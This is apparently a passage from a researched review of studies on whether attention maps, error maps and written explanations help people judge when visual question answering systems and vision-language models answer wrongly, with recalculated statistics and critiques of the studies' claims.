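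Participants' second predictions, about the answer based on their own drawing, improved substantially over the session. But when they made these predictions, they already knew whether the first answer had been right. A participant who noticed that redrawing often left the answer unchanged could predict the second result well without understanding why. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of redrawing might teach people more, and note that the drawing affects only how the network uses the image, not how it processes the question.

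Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, tested repeated editing with a program that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches of its training photographs. Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, saw the program's answer and five matching photographs, then decided whether to accept the answer. In one condition, they could also choose which patches the program used and see the resulting answer, as often as they liked. They did this about twice per decision.

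Participants judged 73.57% of the answers correctly when they could edit the attention map and 72.68% when they could not. The difference is not significant, though with so few participants a benefit of five percentage points remains possible. In both conditions, they accepted about 86% of the right answers but rejected only about 60% of the wrong ones.

Editing did give people some useful information. They rejected wrong answers 52.55% of the time when the answer stayed the same, 62.11% when it changed to another wrong answer, and 65.43% when it changed to the right one. The averages imply that roughly a quarter of the right answers changed during editing, compared with between half and three quarters of the wrong ones, so an answer that changed was more likely to be wrong. But someone who rejected every answer that changed and accepted the rest would have been right only about 64% to 73%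 of the time, no better than people did without editing. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the birds were too easy to see for misplaced attention to be a common problem, and that editing would help more in cluttered scenes.

The group that saw all the explanations at once was also no more accurate than the others. In workshop slides, Alipour and colleagues warn that showing several explanations together can reduce accuracy. In interviews after the test, some participants said that there was too much to take in or that the explanations contradicted each other. Contradictions were to be expected because the object map came from a network with a different image encoder and could highlight something that the heat map did not.

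This group also had the least practice, with 56 trials per person, so overload is not the only possible reason for its results. Each trial took about a minute, compared with 13 seconds in the control group. Even if the extra displays did no harm, they took up time that people could have spent watching the system succeed and fail.

### Explanations that people called helpful

Before making their prediction, participants rated how helpful each explanation was. Higher ratings went with more accurate predictions when the system was right, but with less accurate ones when it was wrong (*p* < 0.0001).

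Alipour and colleagues treat the link between ratings and accuracy as evidence that the explanations worked. But the same pattern would appear if participants gave high ratings to explanations that made them expect a right answer. Let *c*(*r*) be the share of trials with rating *r* in which people predict success. Their accuracy is then

$$c(r) \ \text{ when the system is right}, \qquad 1 - c(r) \ \text{ when it is wrong}$$

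Suppose people predict that the system will be right 80% of the time after giving the top rating and 50% of the time after giving the lowest. When the system is right, their accuracy rises with the rating from 50% to 80%, and when it is wrong, their accuracy falls from 50% to 20%. This would happen even if the explanations contained no information about whether the system is right.

People do seem to reason this way. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) found that users more often expected a correct answer when the attention map highlighted the part of the image a person would look at. But a network can attend to the right part of the image and still misread it, as one of Vicki's workers had noticed.

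Participants also rated how much they had relied on the explanations. When the system was wrong, participants did best if they had either relied heavily on the explanations or ignored them completely. In interviews, those who ignored them said they had used similar questions from earlier trials instead. However, participants rated their reliance at the end of the trial, when they may already have known the result. Someone who had correctly predicted a failure might therefore have overstated how much they relied on the explanation.

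The ratings suggest how explanations could improve error detection even though the most highly rated ones misled people. If the groups with explanations caught more errors than the control group, but caught the fewest when they found an explanation helpful, most of the gain must have come from explanations they rated poorly. A heat map that highlights an irrelevant corner of the picture looks like a bad explanation, but it gives the user reason to suspect an error. Alipour and colleagues propose using ratings to guide the design of better explanations, but a designer who followed the ratings alone could remove the explanations that help people notice errors.

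## Showing where the system is likely to err (2021)

A heat map can highlight the right part of the picture even when the answer is wrong. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Knowing What VQA Does Not*, illustrate this with a photograph of a dump truck and the question "What kind of truck is this?" The network answers "pickup", and its attention map highlights the truck. A user who sees the map but not the answer would reasonably expect the answer to be correct.

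To find out how common such maps are, Ray and colleagues compared the network's attention with maps of where people had looked to answer the same questions. They ranked the parts of each image by attention in both maps and calculated how well the rankings agreed. This correlation, which they call the map's relevance, averaged 0.32 when the network was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so users could hardly tell from a map's relevance whether the answer was correct. People who saw the maps were right 56.87% of the time when predicting whether the network would succeed, compared with 57.18% for people who saw none. Ray and colleagues suspect that the maps misled users, but a gap of 0.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

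The problem persists in VLMs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured attention inside and outside the image regions that people had marked as evidence for the answer. The later layers of several models concentrated on the evidence even when the answer was wrong. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "green" when asked about a red traffic light. The paper estimates that, on one dataset, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's occurred even though the model had encoded enough visual evidence to answer correctly. If most errors arise after the model has found the evidence, a map of where it found the evidence will usually look fine even when the answer is wrong.

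### How an error map works

To solve this, Ray and colleagues added a second heat map, the error map, which highlights regions that the network is likely to misinterpret. In the truck example, it highlights the truck too. The user can conclude that the network will use the right part of the picture but probably misinterpret it. If the error map had highlighted the trees in the background instead, the user would have had less reason to worry.

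The error map comes from a separate, smaller network that predicts whether the answering network will fail. It receives four inputs: the image features, the words of the question, the answering network's attention weights and its scores for all 3,129 possible answers. It condenses each input into 96 numbers, joins them into one list and calculates a probability of failure *p*. During training, it learns from questions for which the correct answer is known. If *y* is 1 when the answering network was wrong and 0 when it was right, training minimises

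$$-\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

which is large when the predictor confidently expects the wrong outcome. Ray and colleagues then apply Grad-CAM to the predictor's score for failure, as one would normally apply it to the score for an answer. The resulting map shows which parts of the image contributed most to the prediction of failure.

The researchers also had to decide which attention map to show next to it. The answering network has four layers with 12 attention heads each, and each head produces its own map, so there are 48 possible maps. The baseline map averages the heads of the last layer. A second version uses the single head whose maps best separated right answers from wrong ones on other data. The third comes from the failure predictor, which the researchers trained to reproduce the maps of where people had looked. This human-like map shows where a person would probably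 look, which may differ from where the answering network attended.

### Scoring maps without users

User studies are slow and expensive, so Ray and colleagues devised a measure that simulates how people read a map. It assumes that a user expects success when the attention map highlights relevant parts of the image and failure when it doesn't. An attention map is then helpful if its relevance is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The helpfulness score divides this difference by its standard error:

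$$\text{HELP} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{right}} - \bar{r}_{\text{wrong}}}{\text{SE}(\bar{r}_{\text{right}} - \bar{r}_{\text{wrong}})}$$

where *r̄* is the average relevance. For error maps the sign is reversed, because a relevant error map should indicate failure. When users see both maps, the measure uses the correlation between the two, again with the sign reversed. This version needs no data on where people looked.

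The table shows the scores on 3,120 pairs of image and question.

| Map | Relevance, right answers | Relevance, wrong answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline attention | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| Best single head | 0.35 | 0.31 | 3.87 |
| Human-like attention | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.56 |
| Error map | 0.209 | 0.28 | 4.93 |

The human-like map is by far the most relevant, but it is almost as relevant when the system's answer is wrong. Training a map to look sensible therefore makes it more reassuring but does little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

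The error map scores highest, but the signal is still weak. If the network was right about half the time, a score of 4.93 on 3,120 pairs means that the two averages are only

$$\frac{2 \times 4.93}{\sqrt{3120}} \approx 0.18$$

standard deviations apart. Assuming that relevance follows a bell curve in both cases, someone who relied on this cue alone, with the best possible cut-off, would be right about 54% of the time. Combining the error map with the human-like map gives a score of 7.71, which raises this to about 55%. Users also see the image and the question, so the maps can add to what they already know, but a large improvement would be surprising.

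### What the maps did for people

In the user study, online workers saw an image and a question, predicted whether the network would answer correctly, and earned a bonus for accuracy. Each worker belonged to one of four groups, and five workers in each group judged each image-question pair. Ray and colleagues report the number of judgements but not the number of workers. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

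| What workers saw | Judgements | Overall | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 3,300 | 57.18 | 64.02 | 49.31 |
| Baseline attention | 3,000 | 56.87 | 63.16 | 49.56 |
| Best single head and error map | 2,250 | 60.00 | 59.53 | 60.42 |
| Human-like attention and error map | 3,960 | 60.13 | 65.21 | 55.06 |

Both groups with error maps did about three points better than the group without maps. Workers who saw the map from the best single head caught 11 points more failures but misjudged more right answers, so part of the change came from workers being more suspicious. Workers who saw the human-like map did better on both failures and right answers.

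The averages also imply that the network was right on about 53% of the pairs without maps but 47% of those with the best single head, so the groups did not see equally hard questions. Giving right and wrong answers equal weight removes this difference, along with any benefit from simply doubting the network more. The gain is still 3.3 points with the best single head and 3.5 with the human-like map.

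If all judgements were independent, overall differences this large would arise by chance about 4% and 1% of the time. The judgements were not independent, as in the earlier studies, so the true uncertainty is greater. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the error map, because both groups that saw it also saw a new attention map, and no group saw a new attention map alone.

The paper's summary claims a much larger benefit, an "expected 30%". Ray and colleagues noticed that the helpfulness score was lower on the pairs in the user study than on the full set. They therefore looked at how well people did on subsets of the study with scores close to those of the full set. But the score depends on the number of pairs. With five judgements per pair, the group with human-like maps saw 792 pairs. If the maps were exactly as informative there as on the full set, their score would be

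$$7.71 \times \sqrt{\frac{792}{3120}} \approx 3.9$$

The actual score was 4.37. If each pair counted once, the pairs in the study slightly favoured the maps and there was nothing to correct for. Three points is the better estimate.

### Can a simulated user replace people?

Ray and colleagues report a correlation above 0.97 between their measure and people's accuracy. To get this figure, they drew subsets of the study on which people had done better or worse, calculated each subset's helpfulness score and averaged the results in bins. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual judgements, so even a weak relationship can produce a correlation close to 1.

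The result supports the assumption that people treat relevance as a sign of success. If they do, they will be more accurate on pairs where relevance and success go together. But a designer needs to know whether the measure can pick the better of two explanations, and the study has only three explanations to compare. Their scores on the study pairs were 0.57, 2.54 and 4.37, and people's accuracy was 56.87%, 60.00% and 60.13%. Accuracy rose with the score, but it barely improved between 2.54 and 4.37.

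It is also easy for a map to score well on this measure without showing how the network reached a particular answer. Ray and colleagues gave every image the same map, a blob in the centre, which scored 2.35 and beat the network's real baseline attention. They argue that the blob is still informative, because the network tends to be right when the relevant object is in the middle of the picture.

Other researchers have replaced users with programs that learn to use explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains such programs on particular tasks and compares them with people, including 20 online workers per type of explanation. The simulations are meant to identify promising explanations before researchers test them on people, so they don't need to be as accurate as simulations that would replace those tests.

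More recent simulations use language models, which bring knowledge of their own. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers. The classifier got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Several scored above 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's output, so they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations then added little. When the researchers hid the category names to prevent this, the explanation that helped most was one that only revealed the names.

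*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also gives direct evidence that simulated users can differ from real ones. A language model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Seeing explanations raised the 28 participants' confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. A simulation that measures only accuracy would not detect the rise in confidence.

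### Would a single number do?

An error map is a visual prediction of failure. It reflects what the failure predictor has learned about the answering network's mistakes, and it doesn't necessarily show what went wrong in a particular case. For example, the predictor may have learned that the network often confuses trucks, but not why.

The predictor's forecast was right about 70% of the time, so users who simply followed it would have beaten the best group who saw the maps by ten points. Ray and colleagues never showed users the forecast, but they turned it into a heat map to score with their automatic measure. The map had a blob in the centre when the forecast was success and random patches when it was failure. Although it conveyed nothing beyond the forecast, it scored 14.51, far above any of the real explanations.

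The error map probably loses much of the forecast of whether the network will fail. Grad-CAM highlights the region where the evidence for failure is strongest, even in a picture that the network will almost certainly get right. The user has to reconstruct the forecast from the overlap of two coarse heat maps. The map does show where the problem is, but this is of little use when the question already names the truck.

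For VLMs too, a model's internal states and the consistency of its answers predict errors better than its attention map. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested three small models in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*. How concentrated a model's attention was had almost no correlation with correctness (0.001 and −0.012 for two measures). The models did need the regions they attended to, since hiding the most attended 30% of the image lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points. A simple program that read the models' internal states predicted correctness far better. On yes/no questions about whether an object was present, it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one more than 95% of the time for two of the three models. Asking a model the same question ten times and counting how often it gave its most common answer also worked fairly well, with a correlation of 0.43.

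Repeating the question works less well when the image is ambiguous. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that models can keep giving the same confident answer to such an image, so they look certain. Their method asks the same question about slightly altered versions of the image and measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

These studies test how well a number predicts errors, but not whether people use it well. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) does test quality scores on users, who judge answers about images they cannot see. So for a one-word answer, a well-calibrated number would probably work at least as well as an error map, though the 2021 study did not compare the two on people.

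### Marking doubtful claims

A single confidence score is less useful when the answer is a paragraph. If a description makes twenty claims and one is false, an overall confidence of 80% doesn't show the user which one to check. Researchers have therefore moved from marking doubtful regions of the image to marking doubtful words in the answer. *HalLoc* (2025) provides 155,000 examples marked this way, which can be used to train programs that warn users about likely errors. In a competition described in *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), programs had to estimate, for every character of a VLM's answer, the probability that it belonged to a false claim. They also had to classify the errors as invented content, wrong descriptions, misread text or miscounts.

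In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested a related idea with 15 blind or low-vision people. Their system had three VLMs each describe an image three times. Another model broke the nine descriptions into individual facts and summarised where they agreed and disagreed. For a photograph of a room, for example, the summary listed the main piece of furniture as a bed according to one model and an armchair or couch according to another. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims.

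Participants found 0.53 errors per image with a single description, 2.24 with a list of all nine and 2.62 with the combined description and summary. They were usually right when they called a claim false or unverifiable (18 out of 23 times with a single description and 91 out of 104 with the summary). But nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so the nearly fivefold increase overstates how much better people became at spotting them. Participants' average rating of the descriptions' reliability fell from 5.78 to 3.93 out of 7, which is appropriate for the difficult images the researchers had chosen but could be too low for easy ones.

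Marks can also give users false confidence in whatever is left unmarked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which marks uncertain passages in the output of text models, warns that users may assume someone has checked the rest. The danger is greatest with errors that a model repeats every time, such as "grito", because consistency-based methods do not mark them.

Another approach is to restrict what the model can use, so that its answer has to depend on the highlighted region. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about scanned documents. It draws a box around the part of the page predicted to contain the answer, crops the page to that box and answers from the crop alone. On average, the box covered 70% of the area containing the correct answer when the system was right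 and 13% when it was wrong, a far clearer difference than Ray and colleagues found with attention maps. The 17 participants in a user evaluation could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and could often read the correct answer in the box themselves.

The restriction reduces accuracy. On the larger of two datasets, the system answered 61% of questions correctly, compared with 80% for a similar model that could use the whole page. The restriction also suits documents better than photographs, because the answer to a question about a document is usually printed somewhere on the page. In the dump truck example, the box could contain the whole truck and the system could still answer "pickup".

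## Whether explanations reveal what a system is bad at (2020 and 2024)

An error map or a mark on a doubtful word applies to a single answer. Someone who asks a system many questions also needs to know which skills it lacks, so they know which questions to avoid and which answers to check. Average accuracy doesn't show this. On the test by Su and colleagues, for example, GPT-6 Astra was far better at recognising shapes than at counting, a difference its overall score doesn't show.

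A small calculation shows how much this knowledge can be worth. SVQA, a system from 2020, answered 81.21% of questions about actions correctly, 70.83% of those about attributes such as colour, 64.46% of those about objects and 45.78% of those that required counting. Suppose a user asks equally many questions of each kind and has time to check a quarter of the answers. Checking at random catches a quarter of the errors. Checking only the counts catches

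$$\frac{0.5422}{0.1879 + 0.2917 + 0.3554 + 0.5422} \approx 39\%$$

of them, for the same effort.

### Ranking four kinds of question

*The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested whether watching a system work teaches people which kinds of question it answers more accurately, and whether attention maps help them learn this. The first system, SVQA, weights the cells of a grid, like the network whose map users could redraw. The second, SOBERT, also receives features of objects found by a detector, and combines them with the question in a small version of BERT, a network originally built for text. SOBERT was more accurate than SVQA on all four kinds of question (88.35%, 86.63%, 71.84% and 60.14%), and the kinds ranked in the same order for both systems.

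Each of four groups of ten people worked with one system, with or without attention maps. In every trial, participants saw an image and a question, then the system's five highest-scoring answers with their probabilities and an overall confidence figure. The groups with maps saw the map before the answers and rated how much it helped them understand the system's performance. Each participant completed 25 blocks of four trials, one for each kind of question, and after each block ranked the four by how well the system had done.

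The researchers scored the rankings by their correlation with the system's true order. The paper gives no formula, but the usual one for four ranked items is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{4} d_i^2$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the place a user gave to item *i* and its true place. A perfect ranking scores 1, and swapping two neighbours lowers the score to 0.8. These were the correlations at the end of the study:

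| System | Without attention maps | With attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| SVQA | 0.757 | 0.805 |
| SOBERT | 0.611 | 0.921 |

Alipour and colleagues conclude that the maps improved users' understanding of both systems. For SVQA, the gain is small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). For SOBERT, it is large, but partly because the group without maps scored 0.15 lower than the SVQA group without maps. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance with ten people per group. The reported *p*-value for SOBERT, 3.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, is so small that the test probably treated repeated rankings by the same people as independent.

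With both systems, the groups with maps improved faster in the early blocks. This matches the hint from the other 2020 study that explanations mainly help newcomers. A curve fitted to the SOBERT group's progress levels off at a perfect correlation of 1, but that is the highest value the researchers allowed.

It is less obvious what the score measures. Participants ranked four trials they had just seen, while the researchers compared the ranking with the system's accuracy over thousands of questions. If the system happened to get the count right and the action wrong, an accurate description of the block would lower the score. Suppose a user always ranks right answers above wrong ones and breaks ties at random. With SVQA's accuracies, the expected score is

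$$0.4\,\big[1.5\,(0.8121 - 0.4578) + 0.5\,(0.7083 - 0.6446)\big] \approx 0.23$$

The actual scores were much higher, so users may have relied on earlier blocks or on their own ideas about what is hard for a machine. Or the researchers may have averaged the ten users' rankings before computing the correlation, which would raise the figure to around 0.6 without any user knowing more.

Since both systems have the same order, the study also can't separate knowledge of one system from knowledge of what VQA systems generally do badly. Knowing the general weaknesses helps a lot in predicting those of a single system. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) compared open VLMs on seven visual skills. The average accuracy of the other models identified a model's weaker skill in 94% of pairs of skills, with larger gaps weighted more heavily. A participant who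 had heard that AI miscounts would therefore have started with an advantage, although untrained people in the Vicki study often expected Vicki to count well.

Only the groups that saw the maps had to stop in every trial and consider how well they understood the system's performance. This alone could have made them better at ranking it, and the study had no group with random maps to rule that out.

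### A weakness chosen by the experimenters

When a system miscounts, researchers can rarely be sure why, so Sieker, Junker and colleagues created a known weakness in *The Illusion of Competence* (2024). They gave VQA systems images in either colour or grayscale, while participants always saw the colour version and did not know that the system's image might be grayscale. This resembles a robot whose camera has stopped transmitting colour.

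Half of the items came from VQA-X, a dataset of everyday photographs with questions such as "What season is it?" and human-written explanations. The other half came from CLEVR-X, which uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects that differ in size, colour, material and shape. A typical question is whether there are more large yellow shiny objects than metal things. The CLEVR-X explanations come from a program that has the full list of objects in each scene, so they are always accurate.

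The researchers took answers and explanations from three systems trained on colour images and on the explanations in these datasets. They kept only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in grayscale. This selection matters because removing colour does not always make answers worse. *ColorBench* (2025) includes tasks with colour illusions and mimicry in which colour can mislead VLMs.

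The final set had 128 items, half of them from the grayscale condition. In one experiment, 80 people saw only the answers, and in the other, 80 people saw the answers with explanations. Each person judged 32 items from a mixture of systems, datasets and colour conditions. They first said whether the answer was correct, and those with explanations also rated the explanation's fluency and how well it fitted the answer and the image. Everyone then rated their agreement, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), that the AI correctly recognised shapes, colours and materials, understood the general scene and was competent overall. They could also answer "I don't know".

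If explanations expose the weakness, people who see them should rate the system low on colour in the grayscale condition and higher on the other skills. The table shows the average ratings, with each combination of system and dataset weighted equally.

| | Grayscale (answer wrong), no explanation | Grayscale, with explanation | Colour (answer right), no explanation | Colour, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
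| Colours | 1.74 | 2.20 | 4.45 | 4.43 |
| Shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 | 4.44 | 4.42 |
| Materials | 1.88 | 2.52 | 4.32 | 4.38 |
| General scene | 1.96 | 2.44 | 4.48 | 4.40 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 | 4.48 | 4.29 |

When the answer was wrong, explanations led people to rate the systems higher on every ability, including recognising colours, even though the systems could not detect colour at all.

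### An illusion of competence

Sieker and colleagues conclude that explanations make a system look more competent regardless of its actual performance. The increase for wrong answers is probably real. If participants' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two groups of 80 has a standard error of

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{80}} \approx 0.13$$

and the rating for colours rose by 0.46, more than three times as much.

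The claim does not hold for right answers, where explanations lowered the average rating for overall competence from 4.48 to 4.29. The paper cites this significant difference as further support for its conclusion, but the difference is in the opposite direction. The drop came entirely from VQA-X, while ratings on CLEVR-X rose a little. It was largest for PJ-X, a system that answers first and then writes a separate explanation. Participants rated how well its explanations fitted the image at 3.63, compared with at least 4.53 for the other systems, so a poor explanation can apparently make a correct answer look less impressive.

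Explanations brought the ratings for good and bad answers closer together. The ratings for overall competence were 2.77 points apart without explanations and 2.25 points apart with them. The smaller gap is a problem for a partner who needs to tell good answers from bad ones, but it is not the same as indiscriminate trust.

Participants also recognized 88% of the wrong answers as incorrect without explanations and 90% with explanations, which is unsurprising because they could see the image. An overall rating of 2.05 is still well below the middle of the scale, so they hardly considered the system competent.

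Some of the higher ratings may be justified. An explanation that correctly mentions two metal spheres shows that the system can still recognise shapes and materials, which users can't tell from a wrong "yes" alone. Sieker and colleagues had predicted that ratings of overall competence would rise for this reason, but they did not measure how well the other skills worked without colour. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) trained simple programs to identify objects from the internal signals of image networks, and these did worse on grayscale images. Therefore, only the higher rating for colours is certainly a mistake.

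Explanations seem to have made the system's weakness in colour recognition easier to spot on CLEVR-X but harder to spot on VQA-X. On CLEVR-X, participants rated colour recognition 0.33 points below the average of the other three skills without explanations and 0.65 points below it with them. On VQA-X, the gap shrank from 0.19 to 0.09 points with explanations. Sieker and colleagues did not test this difference between the datasets, and each gap is based on only 32 items, so the difference needs confirmation.

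One plausible reason is that 59 of the 64 CLEVR-X questions mention colour, compared with 3 of the 64 VQA-X questions. When NLX-GPT, one of the other two systems, justified a wrong answer with "a large yellow shiny cylinder", participants could see that there was no such cylinder. In the question about the season, it wrongly answered "fall" and gave the explanation "the trees are green and the grass is dry". The trees in the photograph were green, so the explanation made the system's ability to recognise colour seem intact.

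### What the explanations would have had to say

NLX-GPT could not detect that the trees were green. It learned to write answers and explanations as a single sentence by imitating examples, and those examples describe trees as green. It could also copy a colour from the question, as it probably did with the yellow cylinder. This training does not reward a system for leaving out colours it cannot detect.

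For an explanation to reveal missing colour, it has to be more likely when colour is missing than when it is present. If *e* is the explanation, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{gray} \mid e)}{P(\text{colour} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{gray})}{P(e \mid \text{colour})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{gray})}{P(\text{colour})}$$

If a system writes "the trees are green" equally often in both conditions, the first fraction on the right is 1, and even an ideal reader learns nothing from the sentence. A wrong colour is more informative, because a system that sees colour rarely names a wrong one. But the reader still can't tell from it whether the system can't see colour at all or made a single mistake.

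Participants noticed that many explanations were false. In the grayscale condition, they rated how well the explanations fitted the image at about 1.8 out of 5. They still gave the system some credit, perhaps because the explanations were fairly fluent or partly true. A common automatic measure, which compares the meaning of an explanation with that of the dataset's reference explanation, gave scores of 0.71 to 0.76 in colour and 0.70 to 0.74 in grayscale. A developer who relied on it would have seen almost no difference between explanations that people rated at opposite ends of the scale.

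An informative explanation would have shown that the image contained no colour and that the system answered "green" because trees usually are. Showing participants the image as the system received it would have been even simpler. For weaknesses that leave no visible trace in the input, a program could recolour an object and show whether the answer changes. Alipour and colleagues used similar edited photographs in 2021. If a system answers "red" whether a ball is red or blue, the user knows what is wrong without interpreting a sentence.

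### Why the two studies disagree

The studies' seemingly opposite results may be compatible, because rankings and ratings capture different changes. If an explanation raises users' ratings of every skill by half a point, the ranking stays the same. Alipour and colleagues' rankings would therefore not have shown the general rise in ratings that Sieker and colleagues found. Users may also rank a system's skills correctly and still expect too much of all of them.

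Participants also had different opportunities to learn. In the ranking study, they watched one system for 100 trials, and it was weak at counting throughout. In the grayscale study, each person saw 32 items from several systems, and half of the answers came from systems with full colour input. Sieker and colleagues mixed the items so that participants would not get used to one pattern, but this left no single system with a lasting weakness to learn about. Their experiment shows how people judge individual answers, which may differ from the mental model they would form of a system that always received grayscale input.

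The groups without explanations also differed between the studies. In the ranking study, they saw five answers with probabilities, which can expose a weakness in counting if the system splits its probability between "3", "4" and "5". In the grayscale study, they saw a single answer. The explanations differed too. The attention maps of 2020 came directly from the calculation that produced the answer and contained no words. A written explanation names colours, materials and objects, and readers can take each correct name as evidence of a skill, whether or not the system used that skill.

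The rise in ratings for wrong answers is much better established than the benefit of attention maps, because it was measured with 80 people per group rather than ten. If both results are right, an attention map may help people learn where a system is weak over many trials, while a fluent written explanation makes each failure look slightly less serious.

Text also improved people's impressions in a recent study outside VQA. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss and Schmitt (2026) showed 128 people visual explanations of AI decisions, with and without text written by a multimodal language model. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of how well they understood the visual explanations by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. These ratings don't measure whether people actually understood more.

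### Missing colour and newer models

The systems in the grayscale study were small and specialised, but many current VLMs still don't reliably mention that a photograph has no colour. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva showed three smaller open VLMs grayscale pictures of 708 kinds of object and asked what colour each object was. The models gave the expected answer, gray, for only 15% to 23% of the objects. Some of the other answers may have been reasonable, since a grayscale picture can also look black or white, but the researchers suspect that the object's usual colour influenced the models' answers.

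Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, used black-and-white line drawings coloured in to varying degrees. When a drawing had no colour, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B still named one in 15% to 25% of cases if the object had a typical colour, but not if it was an abstract shape. Claude Opus 4.6 and the 173 human participants never made this mistake.

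The researchers also asked the models and the people how much of an object must be red for it to count as red. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases with objects that have a typical colour. In one example, it set the threshold at half, described the apple as mostly white and still answered "red". It could estimate the amount of colour quite accurately when asked, so misjudgement was not the cause. People also departed from their stated thresholds, calling things coloured at about half the share they had named, but they did so equally for apples and pentagons. A partner could learn to correct for such a regular bias, but GPT-5-mini's departures depended on the object, so its stated rule was a poor guide to its next answer.

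Models can also describe images that were never supplied. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about missing images. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases. These descriptions looked just like those of real images, so a user whose upload had failed would not have learned this from the explanation. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers to the same kind of question with and without images, which applies the test for missing colour to the whole picture. If the answers hardly differ, the model is not basing them on the image.

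### Asking a model about its weak skills

Instead of relying on explanations, a user could ask a VLM which skills it lacks. Kim and Moon tried this with 33 models. They showed each model two example questions that tested a skill, such as visual mathematics or reading text, and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly. The open models' predictions identified the weaker of two skills in only 52% of pairs, barely better than guessing. When asked directly which of two skills they were better at, these models chose correctly in 42% of pairs.

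GPT-6.1 Terra predicted its average accuracy well but did not correctly predict its weakest task. It predicted that it would answer 86% of the questions correctly and got 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large images, where it got 94%. Counting gets harder with more objects, yet 22 of 27 open models predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. To learn what a model is bad at, a user would do better to look up how other models perform than to ask the model itself.

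Other models' results can't show what is peculiar to one system, though. Kim and Moon found some of this information in the probabilities that a model assigns to its own answers. After removing what the other models' results already predicted, they measured how well the remaining differences in probability matched the remaining differences in accuracy. When they used five questions per skill and didn't tell the model which answers were right, the correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the models' stated predictions. The probabilities are a weak guide to any one model, and users can't see them unless the developer displays them.

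## Judging answers about an image the user cannot see (2025)

Participants in the grayscale study recognised nearly nine in ten wrong answers because they could look at the picture. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues did not show participants the picture. Participants read a question, a VLM's answer and its written explanation, then decided whether the answer was right. Blind users are in this position, as is anyone who has an automated assistant look at web pages for them. Heat maps and error maps are no use to people who cannot see the image, so explanations for them have to use words or numbers.

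An explanation can mislead a user who cannot see the image. In one example, a VLM must choose whether a photograph shows morning, noon, afternoon or dawn. It answers noon, explaining that the sun is at its highest point and citing the lighting, the shadows and a clock on the side of a building. The correct answer is afternoon. The explanation sounds plausible, and a reader could easily miss that it never gives the time on the clock.

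### Two scores for an explanation

The researchers wanted to warn users about explanations like this one, so they devised two scores between 0 and 1. The first, visual fidelity, is the share of an explanation's visual claims that a second model confirms. GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, turns the explanation into *K* yes/no questions about visible details and then answers them while looking at the image:

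$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{\text{number of questions answered yes}}{K}$$

The noon explanation scores 0.50. The building does have a clock, for example, but the shadows do not suggest a sun at its peak.

The second score, contrastiveness, measures how much better the explanation fits the chosen answer than the other options. GPT-4o blanks out every mention of an option in the explanation, which leaves a text *E*, and turns each option into a statement *h<sub>j</sub>*, such as "The photo reflects noon." Another language model estimates the probability that *E* implies each statement. If *h*<sub>0</sub> is the statement for the chosen answer, then

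$$S_{\text{C}} = \frac{P(E \text{ implies } h_0)}{\sum_j P(E \text{ implies } h_j)}$$

In the example, the probability is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and close to 0 for dawn. Contrastiveness is therefore 0.98/(0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01), or about 0.57.

Each score makes up for a weakness in the other. If the VLM had falsely written that the clock showed twelve, contrastiveness would have been high, because its calculation doesn't use the image. If the VLM had mentioned only a building with a clock, every claim would have been true, but the explanation would have fitted all four options. The product of the two scores is high only when both are high. Here it is about 0.29, whereas three older scores based only on the text were between 0.88 and 1.00 for the same explanation.

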